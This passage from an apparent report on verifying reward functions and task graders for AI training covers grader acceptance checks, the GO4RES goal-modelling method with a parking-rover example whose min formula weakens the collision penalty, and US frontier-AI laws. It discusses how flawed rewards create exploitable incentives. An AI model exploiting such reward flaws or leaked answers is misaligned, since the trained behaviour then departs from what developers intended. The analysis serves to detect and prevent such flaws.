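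Automatic acceptance checks of this kind already exist. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) describes a system that generates simulated work tasks and inspects each one before release. The system runs the task's grader on a correct solution and on incomplete, malformed and untouched ones. It also applies fixed rules about permissions, leaked answers and the structure of the score, which must have at least three meaningful parts. It rejects any task that still fails after several rounds of revision.

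None of these rules restricts the language of the grader. A laboratory could add one that requires suppliers to write the scoring formula in a core that tools can read and to list all outside detectors. This would take suppliers little work, since the formula is usually short. Requiring the detectors to be in the core as well would rule out most software tasks, so no laboratory that trains coding agents would want that.

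Hubs that host environments have less reason to be strict. Prime Intellect has paid people to contribute to its Environments Hub, and rejecting packages would work against that effort. It could instead label the environments whose scoring a tool has analysed and let users filter by that label. If buyers used the filter, suppliers would have a reason to qualify for the label.

### Certification and traceability

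Developers in safety-critical industries are used to both restrictions and paperwork. Under aircraft software standards, they are expected to trace code back to requirements. Carmakers commonly write safety-related software in MISRA C, a restricted form of C with a procedure for documented exceptions.

These rules apply to the software in the vehicle, though, while the reward function stays in the training system. A certifier can test the trained controller without seeing the reward. The reward matters if the certifier also wants evidence of what the developers trained the controller to do.

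*GO4RES*, a 2026 proposal by Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, offers a way to produce such evidence. It treats reward design as a form of requirements modelling, in which engineers break a broad goal into smaller ones until they can measure each. Every measurable goal has a formula that returns a number between 0 and 1, and every branch has a weight. Software then combines the formulas into one reward, so a reviewer can trace each term back to the goal it serves.

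Their example is a rover that learns to park. The main goal has four parts: park in an open space (weight 1), avoid collisions (3), finish quickly (1) and find a spot with enough room for disabled parking (0.5). Avoiding collisions therefore accounts for 3 of the 5.5 units of weight, or about 55 percent. The rover learns to minimize the weighted sum, so each term is a penalty.

Half of the collision penalty depends on the distance to nearby objects, which the rover measures with a laser scanner and a radar. The scanner gets a weight of only 0.3, because fog can make it unreliable:

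`min(0.3 * (1 - laser_distance), 1 * (1 - radar_distance))`

This formula does the opposite of what the designers intended. If both sensors report an object at a distance of 0.2, the laser term is 0.24 and the radar term is 0.8. The formula takes the minimum, so the reward uses the laser reading, which the designers trust less. If the radar detects nothing ahead, the penalty is zero even when the laser detects something touching the rover's side.

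Interval analysis would also show that the expression never exceeds 0.3. Its largest contribution to the total is therefore 3/5.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.08, while the penalty for taking too long can reach 1/5.5 ≈ 0.18. A separate bumper sensor still penalises collisions, but the rover has little incentive to keep its distance. Replacing `min` with `max` fixes the formula.

Tracing this term back to "avoid collisions" wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the term does belong to that goal. A certifier would also need to check the arithmetic. The notation makes this easy because it combines the goals using only weighted sums, minimums and maximums. The formulas for individual goals, however, can contain any code. Chan and colleagues also apply the method to a formula that NASA researchers used to design an antenna, but they give no training results for either example. They acknowledge that an expert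 still has to choose the goals and weights.

### What the new AI laws require

The new American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, don't appear to cover reward specifications. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the main duties of large developers under that act and California's SB 53, which are to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). These duties concern how a company manages severe risks, and none requires it to write rewards in a particular language or document them in a particular way.

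The laws could still matter indirectly. If a developer promised in its published framework that someone would review every reward before a large training run, an auditor could presumably ask for proof. A list of detectors with recorded approvals would be much easier to produce than an explanation of several thousand Python packages.
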